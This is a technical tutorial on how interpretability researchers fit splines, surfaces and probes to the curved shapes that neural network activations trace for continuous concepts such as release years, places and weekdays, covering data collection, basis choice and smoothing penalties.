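# Fitting curves and surfaces to the way neural networks represent continuous concepts

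## What it means for a network to represent a quantity along a curve

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer to produce an output. Interpretability research studies what these numbers represent. Some represent continuous quantities, such as the year a song came out, the location of a city, or the distance from a robot's gripper to a cup. As such a quantity changes, the network's internal numbers often move along a curve that bends through several dimensions, or over a surface if the quantity has two coordinates. Researchers recover these shapes by fitting smooth functions to many examples for which they know the quantity's value. They usually use a spline, a curve built from polynomial pieces that join smoothly.

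### A song title and its year

A language model splits a string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. An activation is the value of that vector at a given token after a given layer. In the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 entries. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the titles and creators of about 31,000 songs, films and books through Llama 2, saved the activation at the last token of each, and paired it with the release date. Below, x is the activation and z is the value of the concept, which in this example is the release year, 1975.

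A linear probe predicts z from x with a weighted sum, w·x + b. There are 4,096 weights to set, so plain least squares can easily fit accidents of the training titles. Ridge regression guards against this by minimising

Σ (zᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the price of large weights. The usual score is R² on titles that played no part in the fit: one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared error of always guessing the mean year. Perfect prediction scores 1, and the mean scores 0. For release dates in the smallest Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe reached 0.788, so its typical error was a little under half of what guessing the mean would give.

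The same probes scored only 0.219 for places in New York City, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) concludes that scores at that level could reflect either a map of the city or cues in the wording of the place names.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the activations, not the years. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two or three components shows the activations in the dimensions where they are most spread out.

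The score of 0.788 means that the activations of later titles tend to lie further along one direction. It doesn't measure how the activations vary in the other 4,095 dimensions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, points out that the path of the activations can take any shape in the directions a probe ignores without changing the probe's accuracy.

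### The curve and its two dimensions

If we could change only a song's release year and record the activation each time, the activations would trace a path. Formally, a map φ sends each concept value z to a point φ(z) in activation space, and the feature manifold is the set of all these points. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) requires φ to be continuous, so that the path has no gaps, and to send different values to different points, so that the path never crosses itself. An interval of years then gives a curve with two ends, a cyclic quantity such as the date within the year gives a closed loop, and a rectangle of latitudes and longitudes gives a sheet.

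The word "manifold" implies more regularity than anyone has established. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that their use of it is part convention and "partly hope".

The intrinsic dimension of such a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a year and two for a place. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole shape. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, explain the difference with a ring. A single angle locates every point on the ring, even if the ring is warped so that it occupies three or more dimensions instead of two. In measured data, noise adds a little variance in every direction, so the embedding dimension also depends on a cut-off.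 A common rule counts the principal components needed to reach 80% of the variance.

Fitting a curve requires both the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of inputs the fitted function takes, and the embedding dimension, which is the number of directions in which its output must vary. A linear probe's score is a poor guide to either, as two small calculations show.

Suppose z is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and is represented without noise by one turn around a circle, φ(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). Projecting the circle onto any direction in the plane gives a sine wave in z, which takes nearly all its values twice per turn. The best linear prediction of z therefore has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. A noisy straight-line representation could give the same R², but here more data would not improve it.

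Suppose a quantity z runs evenly along half a circle. The curve turns through 180 degrees and needs two dimensions, but the coordinate parallel to its diameter increases all the way along it, and the best linear probe for z has an R² of 96/π⁴, about 0.986. So a probe can be nearly perfect even when the curve bends strongly. This happens in real networks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe with an R² of 0.985 for the number of characters in a line of text, which the model represents along a twisting curve in six dimensions.

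Whether a shape is an open arc or a closed circle can also depend on facts outside the network. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* found an open arc for wrist angle in the robot-control model MolmoBot. Although rotation in general is cyclic, the arc is open because the robot's wrist joint has limits and cannot turn all the way round.

### Everything else the input means

Nobody can change a song's year and nothing else. "Bohemian Rhapsody" is also a song rather than a film, by a British band, with a particular last token, and the activation reflects all of this at once. The standard model of how these things combine is addition:

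x = φ(z) + η,

where φ(z) is the contribution of the year and η is the contribution of everything else the input means. This is the superposition hypothesis in its simplest form for a continuous concept. If it holds, a change of context slides the whole curve to another place in activation space without changing its shape, which is what makes it reasonable to speak of "the" curve for release years.

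Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a fuller version, in which each activation is a sum of many features, only a few of them active on any one input. Each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that unit vectors from two different ones have a dot product of at most some small δ. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues work with a similar sum of curved shapes and say they are not claiming that real networks satisfy it. That caution seems right, because the additive model is an assumption that makes the curve estimable, and it may not hold.

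It also explains why a plot of raw activations rarely shows a curve. Each title sits at φ(z) plus its own η, and η usually varies far more than φ(z). PCA orders directions by variance, so the first components mostly capture η. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this when their first several principal components grouped the inputs by entity type.

There are two ways to reduce the effect of η. One is to use a probe to find a direction w along which η hardly varies, so that w·x is close to w·φ(z) plus a constant. The other is to average activations. If η is independent of z, the mean activation over all titles from one year (the centroid for that year) equals φ(z) plus a constant, up to sampling error. If Gurnee and Tegmark's 31,000 titles were spread evenly over 1950 to 2020, there would be about 440 a year, and averaging them would shrink the random spread of η about twentyfold.

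Independence matters a lot here. If the early years hold mostly songs and the late years mostly books, the centroids drift from the "song" region towards the "book" region, and this drift looks just like part of the curve. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the types of entity in their data are unevenly distributed in time. Even a true curve through the centroids describes only averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that individual tokens need not lie near it, as the additive model would predict wherever η is large.

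### What a straight read-out gets from a bent curve

It might seem that bending puts the year out of a linear probe's reach. In fact bending adds to what a linear probe can read. Write the curve in coordinates,

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where u₁ to u_d are fixed vectors that span the flat space containing the curve, d is the embedding dimension, and f₁ to f_d are ordinary functions of the year. The dot product with any direction w is

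w·φ(z) = (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z).

Each direction in activation space thus gives one function of z. Up to an added constant, these functions are exactly the weighted sums of f₁ to f_d.

A straight line has only one coordinate, f₁(z) = z, so every read-out from it rises or falls steadily with the year. Adding a second coordinate, z², bends the line into a parabola. A read-out can then also peak at any chosen year, such as 1985, because −(z − 1985)² is a weighted sum of z², z and a constant. A helix, (z, cos z, sin z), gives both the value of z and its position within a cycle.

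Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that networks bend their curves because the extra dimensions let later layers read more functions of z with linear operations, which are a large part of how one layer feeds the next. An arc is enough if later layers need only z. To make every polynomial up to order p available, their construction, which keeps all vectors at length one, uses p + 2 dimensions. They offer this explanation as a working hypothesis. It is plausible, but the geometry above holds whether or not it is correct.

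The shape of the curve therefore determines which functions are linearly readable. Those functions determine the shape only up to stretching and shearing. For example, a circle and an ellipse give the same functions, the weighted sums of a sine and a cosine. Modell proves that, under the additive model with η independent of z, the coordinates f₁ to f_d for some choice of vectors can be found one at a time. The first is the function of z that a linear function of the activation predicts best, and each later one is the best-predicted function uncorrelated with those before it. Regressing the activations on these functions then gives the vectors. His Manifold Probe uses this result to fit the curve.

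Much of the argument over whether networks represent concepts "linearly" arises because the word has two meanings. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that each feature is a single direction from the claim that features add together and scale with their intensity. A curve in six dimensions contradicts the first claim but is compatible with the second. Engels and colleagues now likewise describe their own multi-dimensional features as linear in that they lie in a flat subspace, and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

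A probe cannot show which of the available functions the network itself uses. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The model's representations of the numbers, from 1 to 1,000, lay on a curve. One direction, with 70% of the variance, carried the numbers' order, which is needed to compare them. The curved remainder carried each number's identity. When they replaced a number's curved remainder with that of a larger number, the model reported the larger number at 92% of the relevant positions, while the outcome of comparisons changed at under 3%. A ridge probe decoded the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that carried order.

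This is a toy model, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Sai Sumedh R., 2026) reports a similar result in a full-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which compares numbers largely through linear representations even though the geometry of its numbers is curved.

### Two places for nonlinearity

Someone who suspects that a straight probe is too simple can add flexibility in the read-out or in the target.

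A more flexible read-out replaces w·x + b with a small neural network g(x) that still predicts z. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this with a network of 256 hidden units. For release dates, the score fell from 0.788 to 0.746 in the smallest Llama 2 model and from 0.885 to 0.884 in the largest. They took the lack of improvement as strong evidence that time is represented linearly, "or at the very least" linearly decodable. Linear decodability is the safer conclusion. On the full circle above, a neural probe would raise the score from 0.61 to nearly 1, because it can compute the angle from the sine and the cosine. On the half circle it could gain at most 0.014, a difference that any real noise would hide. The comparison can therefore detect a closed loop, but it has almost no ability to distinguish an arc from a straight line.

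Flexibility in the target means keeping the read-out straight and changing what it predicts:

f(z) ≈ w·x + b,

where f is a smooth function of the year. On the half circle, two uncorrelated functions of z, a sine and a cosine, each reach an R² of 1, and a third uncorrelated with both scores 0. Counting the functions that a straight read-out can predict thus gives the embedding dimension, which no probe for z alone can give. Each function also comes with a direction in activation space and is easy to plot, since it depends on a single number. The output of a neural probe has no such direction attached.

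Spline methods put the nonlinearity in the functions of z. So do methods that run the regression the other way and predict the activation x from the year z, as x ≈ c + u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z), where c and the uᵢ are fixed vectors. The fitted curve bends because the functions fᵢ are nonlinear; the model only multiplies them by these vectors and adds the results.

If f can be any function, a constant f can be predicted perfectly with w = 0, so the fit has to require that f have mean zero and a fixed variance. Because w has thousands of weights and f is flexible, some f will also match some w·x + b on the training titles by chance, so only its R² on held-out titles counts.

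## Collecting activations and giving each one a concept value

Before fitting a curve or surface, researchers have to choose the prompts, the token and layer at which to read each activation, the number of examples, and which examples to hold out for testing. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because a spline fitted to badly chosen data is still smooth.

### Prompts

A prompt can state the concept value or leave the model to supply it. The title "Bohemian Rhapsody" doesn't contain the year 1975, so any trace of the year in the activation comes from what the model learnt in training. Bhalla and colleagues instead wrote the value into short templates, such as "They are 42 years old." for 99 ages and a sentence about the weather for 150 temperatures. A template holds everything but the value fixed, so a hundred prompts can give a clean curve. But that curve describes one sentence, and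 its shape may partly reflect how we write the value down. When Bhalla and colleagues studied years this way, some of the features they found responded to the last digit, and so switched on every ten years. Refitting with a second template is a useful check. Under the additive model, the curve should move without changing shape, so if the shape does change, part of it came from the wording.

When the model has to recall the value itself, the main problem is obscure and ambiguous names, since an activation can't reflect a date the model never learnt. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only works whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views over three years, and put the creator's name before the title, because a title like "It" is ambiguous without "Stephen King's". They also removed most duplicate place names (the United States has 31 Washington counties).

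They then tested how other changes to the prompt affect the scores. Explicitly asking for the release date or the location made little or no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores surprisingly far, and writing the name in capitals lowered them by a somewhat smaller amount. The bare name is therefore a reasonable default.

### Token and layer

In these language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Most studies therefore use the activation at the last token of a name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. But about a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe at the last token would have read the activation at "Iowa". They rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County". For news headlines, probing worked best at a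 full stop added after the last word, perhaps because the activation there summarizes the sentence.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the choice of token using the days of the week, whose centroids in Llama 3.1 8B lie in calendar order around a ring. They could decode the day almost perfectly from the earliest layers at the weekday's own token, but at the tokens after it, accuracy was mostly near chance and the ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its size. Centroids that collapse towards one point are a good sign that the activations came from the wrong token.

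A prompt may also hold two values of the same concept at different tokens. In "What day is two days after Monday?", the activation at "Monday" represents Monday, while the activation where the answer begins comes to represent Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues could decode the starting day as early as layer 2, but accuracy at the answer position didn't pass 80% until layer 18. Suppose someone collects activations at the weekday token but labels them by the answer. If the prompts combine all seven days with all seven increments, each answer's centroid averages over all seven starting days, so the seven centroids nearly coincide.

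The choice of layer needs the same care. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and Modell's fitted functions of year and place showed the same pattern. But when Modell changed activations to make the model give a different year, the effect peaked at layer 8 or 14 of 32, depending on the work's decade. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. A probe can still read the year at layer 25, but changing it there has no effect, probably because the relevant information has already been copied to later tokens.

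So the best layer depends on the purpose. Any layer on the plateau is suitable for describing the shape, and fits at neighbouring layers should give nearly the same curve. An intervention needs an earlier layer or a later token. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used a later token in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They read layer 28 of 32 at the answer position to be sure that the model had finished computing the geometry. However, activations so close to the output may represent the word the model is about to produce more than the concept behind it.

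### How many examples

A linear read-out from the smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 weights, so with that many training examples or fewer, plain least squares can usually match any target exactly, even random numbers. With a larger number of examples n, its expected training R² on a random target is still 4,096/(n − 1). That is 0.82 for 5,000 examples, 0.28 for the roughly 14,750 titles in Modell's training half, and 0.10 for 40,000 examples. A method that also fits a function of z reaches an even higher training R² by chance.

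The ridge penalty helps, but it also shrinks the true signal. Modell says the sample must be large relative to the dimension, which may mean tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. After filtering, his two datasets had 29,503 works and 17,381 American places. If the sample is too small, the training R² may be far above the test R², the test R² may keep rising as data is added, or two halves of the data may give visibly different curves.

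Averaging needs fewer examples because it only estimates a mean for each concept value, without fitting a read-out. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 prompts for weekdays, 84 for months and 909 for ages. These numbers are enough because the prompt templates hardly vary. With only seven song titles per year, the centroids would mostly reflect other things the titles mean.

For smaller samples, Modell suggests applying PCA first and fitting the curve to the leading components. With 50 components and 1,000 examples, the R² expected by chance is only 0.05. However, PCA can discard a concept that accounts for little of the variance. For example, a direction might hold one ten-thousandth of the total variance, nearly all of it due to the year. That direction would predict the year almost perfectly, but PCA would rank it below every direction with more variance. PCA can also discard part of a concept.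 A curve usually has one long coordinate and several smaller bends, so keeping too few components can preserve the long coordinate and lose the bends, which makes the curve look straighter than it is.

Gupta and colleagues found that for sentences of the form "It was 3 pm on Monday", the first component, which explained 19.5% of the variance, almost entirely represented the time of day. The weekdays formed a ring in the second and third components, which together explained another 25%, so keeping only the first two components would have flattened the ring into a line.

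As Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes more principal components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose quickly, while R² rose much more slowly. They took this to mean that the model represents the quantity in its own coordinates, and that the probe needs many more weights to convert these into calendar years or degrees. The result could also come from a curve whose smaller bends lie in later components. In either case, the percentage of variance retained is a poor guide to how many components to keep. It is better to add components until the validation score and the fitted shape both stop changing. PCA also discards nothing when the sample spans fewer dimensions than the number kept. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced their activations to 64 dimensions, but 49 centred activations span at most 48.

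### Matched variants

Averaging reduces the contribution of context, η, only slowly. Where the concept value is a word in the text, there is a faster way. Write x(c, d) for the activation when context c ends in weekday d. Under the additive model,

x(c, d) = φ(d) + η(c).

If we run the same context with all seven weekdays and subtract the mean of the seven activations from each, η(c) cancels because it is the same in all of them. This leaves φ(d) minus the average of φ over the week.

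Gupta and colleagues did this with 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and recorded the activations at layer 28. Before the subtraction, activations for one weekday were scattered around their centroid by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Neighbouring centroids are 0.90 of a radius apart, so the days overlapped heavily. After it, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the days formed seven separate clusters.

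About seven eighths of the squared scatter was a shift common to all seven days. This is good evidence for the additive model, at least for weekdays in this plane, and it comes from individual texts rather than averages. The model is not exact, since some contexts also enlarged or shrank the ring. If removing the common shift had barely reduced the scatter, context and weekday would have been interacting, and one curve for all contexts would make little sense.

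Matched variants also make z and η independent by construction, because every context occurs once with every value. Collected data cannot guarantee this. However, some of the altered texts are false or odd, such as a dated news report with the wrong day. Swapping is also cleanest when each value is a single token, as all seven weekday names are in this model. Swapping is impossible for release years, because editing a song's title doesn't change when the song came out. In that case, one has to average or remove known attributes such as the type of work.

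### Splits

Held-out examples protect against chance matches only if they are unrelated to the training examples. Queen released most of its songs within two decades, and the activation for each title also reflects the word "Queen". If half of those songs are in the training set, a probe can learn roughly when Queen was active and score well on the other half without using any information about the individual songs. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all works by one creator on the same side of the split. They did the same for New York buildings that belong to one complex, such as a university or an airport. Gupta and colleagues located the weekday plane with 16,879 of their excerpts and analysed the other 32,799, with no document contributing to both groups. Matched variants of one text must also stay on the same side. If the score is much lower with a grouped split than with a random one,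 related examples on both sides of the random split were inflating the score.

The test set must not influence the earlier choices either. Trying 32 layers and reporting the best test score gives a figure that is slightly too high. Using a third portion of the data to choose the layer and the number of PCA components avoids this. PCA itself should be fitted only to the training portion.

Leaving out a whole range of values tests whether the fit carries over to values that weren't used to make it. Gurnee and Tegmark measured this with a proximity error, which is the share of items whose predictions land closer to the true value than the prediction for the item itself. Guessing gives 0.5. With the smallest Llama 2, leaving out a decade of releases raised the error only from 0.147 to 0.158, while leaving out an American state raised it from 0.144 to 0.192. Leaving out a type of work, such as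 all the books, raised it more, from 0.224 to 0.305. The predictions were still well ordered, so the main fault seems to be a constant offset, which one would expect when the types of work cluster in different periods.

### When the labels are missing

Sometimes z is unknown, or we know only which examples share a value, not how the values are spaced. We can then use the activations to compute an intrinsic coordinate, a number that gives each example's position along the curve.

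For a closed loop, the simplest coordinate is an angle. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations for each correct answer, applied PCA, and took the angle of each centroid around the origin in the plane of the first two components. This recovered the cyclic order of the weekdays and of the months. The step uses the correct answers to form the averages and relies on knowing that the concept is cyclic, although they call it unsupervised. For letters and ages, which lie on open curves, they used the known order, and they say an unsupervised replacement is still needed. The angle also fails if the loop isn't in the plane of the first two components. In the sentences about clock times, it would have mixed the hour with the weekday.

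A neighbour graph works for open curves and for loops that bend out of a plane. The graph links each activation to its K nearest neighbours, and distance is measured along the shortest path through these links, so that it follows the curve. Modell and colleagues applied this method to activations for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They set K to 10, the smallest value that kept the graph connected, and ranked the activations by their distance from the average activation for 1900. The ranking matched the order of the years with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

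They also proved when such distances give the spacing of the values and not only their order. Scale the activations to length one, and suppose that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them, as g(d²), with g decreasing at zero. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, a short step has a squared length of about −2g′(0)d². Adding up the steps along any path gives

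length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

Distance along the curve is then proportional to distance in the concept, even where straight-line distance is not. But one must know how to measure distance in the concept. Calendar years did not work, because the curve was stretched towards the end of the century. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the two distances had a correlation of 0.99. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the order alone could not have shown which scale to use. Noise is also a practical problem, because a single false link across a fold creates a shortcut that ruins many distances. Modell and colleagues say one often has to prune the graph by hand.

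Both methods need activations in which the concept already stands out. For the years in GPT-2, a sparse autoencoder isolated the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list of thousands. Bhalla and colleagues found that a single feature usually covers only part of a curve. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. To see the whole curve, one has to find the features that together cover it.

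Similar directions are a poor clue, since features for opposite ends of a curve may point in quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active on an input and −1 if not, and fitted the Ising model from physics,

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two features once all the others are taken into account. A strong positive coupling joins features that are active together. A strong negative one joins features that exclude each other, as "cold" and "hot" do, and this too suggests a common curve. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the features by the size of their couplings, and a check with PCA keeps the groups whose activity has only a few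 dimensions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which Goodfire had already studied with labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Goodfire calls the approach unreliable because many features respond to several things at once, which makes the couplings between features less clear. It also doubts that grouping features after training is the most efficient route. The groups don't come with coordinates, so a person still has to look at the inputs, decide what varies along the shape, and get positions from an angle, a graph or labels.

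A coordinate computed from the activations also makes the later fit look better than it should. Sorting points by their position along a curve guarantees that some smooth curve will pass near them, so a high R² for predicting those same activations from the coordinate means little. A fairer test compares the coordinate with data not used to compute it, such as the true concept values for even a small sample of the inputs.

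## Choosing the smooth functions and how much they may bend

Some fits predict the activation from z, and others predict a function of z from the activation. Both need smooth functions of the concept value. A computer can't search over all smooth functions, so one fixes a list of m known functions h₁ to hₘ, the basis functions, and searches over their weighted sums:

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + … + βₘhₘ(z).

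The function f is linear in the weights β, however curved the basis functions are, so least squares finds the best weights as in linear regression. H is the matrix of values hⱼ(zᵢ), with a row for each example and a column for each basis function, so the fitted values are Hβ.

The basis limits which shapes a fit can produce. If every coordinate of a curve is a weighted sum of 1, cos z and sin z, the curve is an ellipse (or one flattened into a line segment), whatever the activations look like. An ellipse fitted with that basis is therefore no evidence that the network uses one. In general, if some weighted sum of the m basis functions is a nonzero constant, the curve lies in a flat space of at most m − 1 dimensions. Because of these limits, most people start with a basis that can fit almost any smooth shape.

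### Cubic B-splines

A cubic spline is made of cubic pieces joined at knots. Neighbouring pieces have the same value, slope and second derivative at the knot, but their third derivatives may differ. The usual basis for these curves is a set of overlapping humps called B-splines. In *Flexible Smoothing with B-splines and Penalties*, Eilers and Marx (1996) briefly explain how to build them. The construction starts with functions that each equal 1 between two neighbouring knots and 0 elsewhere. Blending two neighbouring functions gives a tent over two intervals, and blending two neighbouring tents gives a rounded hump over three. Blending two of those humps gives the cubic B-spline, which is bell-shaped over four intervals and zero everywhere else.

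Take release years from 1950 to 2020, with a knot every ten years. The seven intervals need ten humps (always three more than the number of intervals), centred on 1940, 1950 and so on up to 2030. The outermost humps have their centres outside the range but still reach into it. The hump for 1980 starts from zero in 1960, reaches 1/6 in 1970 and 2/3 in 1980, and falls back through 1/6 in 1990 to zero in 2000. In 1980 itself, only three humps are above zero, so

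f(1980) = (β₁₉₇₀ + 4β₁₉₈₀ + β₁₉₉₀)/6,

where each weight carries the year of its hump. Halfway between knots, in 1985, four humps contribute, with values 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48.

The values add up to 1 in every year, so equal weights give a constant. Weights that rise in equal steps give a straight line. Changing β₁₉₈₀ alone moves the curve only between 1960 and 2000, so an odd batch of titles from the 1950s has almost no effect on the fit for the 2010s.

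### Cycles, surfaces and simpler formulas

For a cyclic concept, the humps wrap around, so a hump that runs off one end comes back in at the other. This gives as many humps as intervals, and the curve closes without a corner. But a periodic spline closes every curve, even one that is really open, such as the arc for the robot's wrist angle. If it is unclear whether the curve closes, an ordinary spline is the safer first fit, because its two ends can meet or stay apart. A periodic spline also needs the right period. For weekdays numbered 0 to 6 the period is 7, and a spline that closes at 6 gives Sunday and Monday the same point.

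A surface needs functions of two coordinates. The tensor-product basis multiplies every hump in the first coordinate by every hump in the second. Ten intervals in each coordinate give 13 humps in each and 169 products. Each direction can have its own smoothing parameter, which helps when the coordinates have different units. But the number of products grows quickly, and they cover a whole rectangle, including any parts without data. A rectangle around the mainland United States also includes a lot of ocean, Canada and Mexico, where the fitted surface is guesswork.

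Thin-plate splines avoid the grid. They centre one function on each data point, and add a plane:

f(z) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + Σ αᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the distance from z to the i-th point. This treats all directions alike, so the two coordinates need comparable units. A degree of longitude at 40° north covers only about three quarters of the distance of a degree of latitude, and using raw degrees would allow more bending per kilometre in one direction than in the other. With thousands of points the basis also becomes too large, and software replaces it with a smaller approximation.

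Wurgaft and colleagues used thin-plate splines for concepts that a model learnt from its prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder, and the prompt was a random walk between neighbouring nodes. A thin-plate spline doesn't by itself close the cylinder's one cyclic coordinate, so they added copies of every point one full period above and below it, and removed the term that is linear in the angle.

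Fourier terms, which are sines and cosines that repeat a whole number of times around the loop, suit a smooth loop because a few of them are enough to describe it. But each wave spans the whole loop, so fitting a sharp bend takes many waves and leaves ripples elsewhere. Fourier terms do badly on an open range because the series has the same value at both ends. If the true function rises steadily from one end to the other, the series has to jump back, and it overshoots by about 9% of the jump on either side. Adding terms narrows the overshoot but doesn't reduce its height.

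Polynomials have no such trouble with open ranges, and a quadratic or cubic is often enough for a gentle arc. High-degree polynomials are risky because they can swing far from the true curve between data points. A standard example is the function 1/(1 + 25z²), which has a single smooth hump between −1 and 1. The degree-10 polynomial through eleven equally spaced points on it rises above 1.9 near the ends, where the true value is about 0.04. A polynomial through eleven centroids could fail in the same way even if the data had no noise.

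Splines also do worst at the ends of the range, where data lie on one side only, but their errors stay smaller. A natural spline has a second derivative of zero at both ends and continues beyond them as a straight line. This condition makes the ends steadier, but it assumes the curve straightens out there, which a half circle does not do. Wurgaft and colleagues used natural splines for letters and ages.

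Where data are sparse, a basis function may cover no examples. The data then don't determine its weight, and plain least squares has no unique solution. One can space the knots so that each interval holds the same number of examples, or keep them evenly spaced and penalise differences between neighbouring weights.

### The roughness penalty

The standard penalty is the integral of the squared second derivative,

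J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz.

Since f″ is the sum of the terms βⱼhⱼ″, squaring it and integrating gives a sum over all pairs of basis functions:

J(f) = Σⱼ Σₖ βⱼβₖ ∫ hⱼ″(z)hₖ″(z) dz = βᵀSβ,

where the matrix S holds the integrals. They depend only on the basis, so one computes them once. For the basis 1, z, z², z³ on the interval from 0 to 1, the second derivatives are 0, 0, 2 and 6z. If β₂ and β₃ are the weights on z² and z³, then J(f) = 4β₂² + 12β₂β₃ + 12β₃². The weights on 1 and z don't appear.

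The fit now minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))² + λJ(f).

Here y is the quantity f is fitted to, either one coordinate of the activation or a linear read-out from it, and λ is the smoothing parameter (separate from the ridge penalty on a probe's weights). The solution is still a single formula, β = (HᵀH + λS)⁻¹Hᵀy. When y is a coordinate of the activation, it is best to use the same λ for all coordinates, so that the fitted curve doesn't depend on the choice of axes in activation space.

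For evenly spaced B-splines, Eilers and Marx replace the integral with the sum of the squares of βⱼ − 2βⱼ₋₁ + βⱼ₋₂, and they show that this sum closely resembles the integral. Each term in the sum is zero when its three neighbouring weights rise or fall in equal steps.

J(f) is zero only for straight lines, f(z) = a + bz, because f″ must be zero everywhere. As λ grows, the fit therefore approaches the best straight line. A periodic spline must return to its starting value, so b must be zero and only constants have zero penalty. As λ grows, a fitted loop therefore shrinks towards a single point.

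The rate of shrinking is easy to calculate for evenly spaced points on a cycle. Differentiating a wave with k periods per cycle twice multiplies it by k², up to a constant, so its penalty grows as k⁴. The smoothing spline is therefore a low-pass filter, of a kind that electrical engineers already used (Craven and Wahba, 1979, *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*). If λ halves the amplitude of the wave with three periods, the fit keeps 99% of the amplitude for one period, 84% for two, and 24% for four. This level of smoothing barely shrinks a plain circle but removes most of any fine structure on it.

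On a surface, the thin-plate penalty adds up the squared second derivatives in all directions, so it doesn't penalize planes. A tensor product with a separate penalty along each coordinate penalizes neither planes nor the twisted surface z₁z₂.

J(f) measures how each coordinate bends as a function of z, which differs from how the path bends in activation space. The years might lie along a straight line, for example, with recent ones further apart. Every coordinate would then bend as a function of the year, and the penalty would pull the fitted spacing towards uniform. The years in GPT-2 were stretched in this way, and replacing z with log(2019 − z) before the fit would remove much of the conflict between the penalty and the data. J(f) also depends on the units of z. Measuring time in decades instead of years makes J(f) a thousand times larger, so a λ of 1 for decades has the same effect as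 a λ of 1,000 for years.

The smoothing penalty can also be placed on derivatives other than the second. Penalising the third derivative adds no penalty for parabolas, so even a heavily smoothed fit can keep a simple bend. Penalising the second derivative is the cautious choice here, because the fit then bends only if the data outweigh the penalty.

With a penalty, the number of knots hardly matters as long as it is large enough. Without a penalty, the knots alone determine how flexible the fit is, so using too few misses the shape of the curve and using too many fits the noise. Eilers and Marx knew of no good general method for choosing the number and positions of the knots. A penalty avoids that search, because one can use plenty of knots and adjust only λ. Modell, for example, used 280 knots for release years and 40 by 80 for places, far more than the fitted functions needed. If doubling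 the number of knots and refitting changes the curve noticeably, there were too few.

### Effective degrees of freedom

The flexibility of a fit depends on both the number of basis functions, m, and the penalty strength, λ, so a basis of 280 functions with a strong penalty may be less flexible than a basis of ten without one. The effective degrees of freedom measure this combined effect. The fitted values are Ay, where A = H(HᵀH + λS)⁻¹Hᵀ, and the effective degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries of A. Each diagonal entry is how far a fitted value moves when its own data point moves by one unit.

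A change of basis makes the sum easier to understand. One can always combine the basis functions into new ones that are uncorrelated over the data and have separate penalties d₁ to dₘ. The penalised fit then multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight of the k-th function by 1/(1 + λdₖ), and

effective degrees of freedom = Σ 1/(1 + λdₖ).

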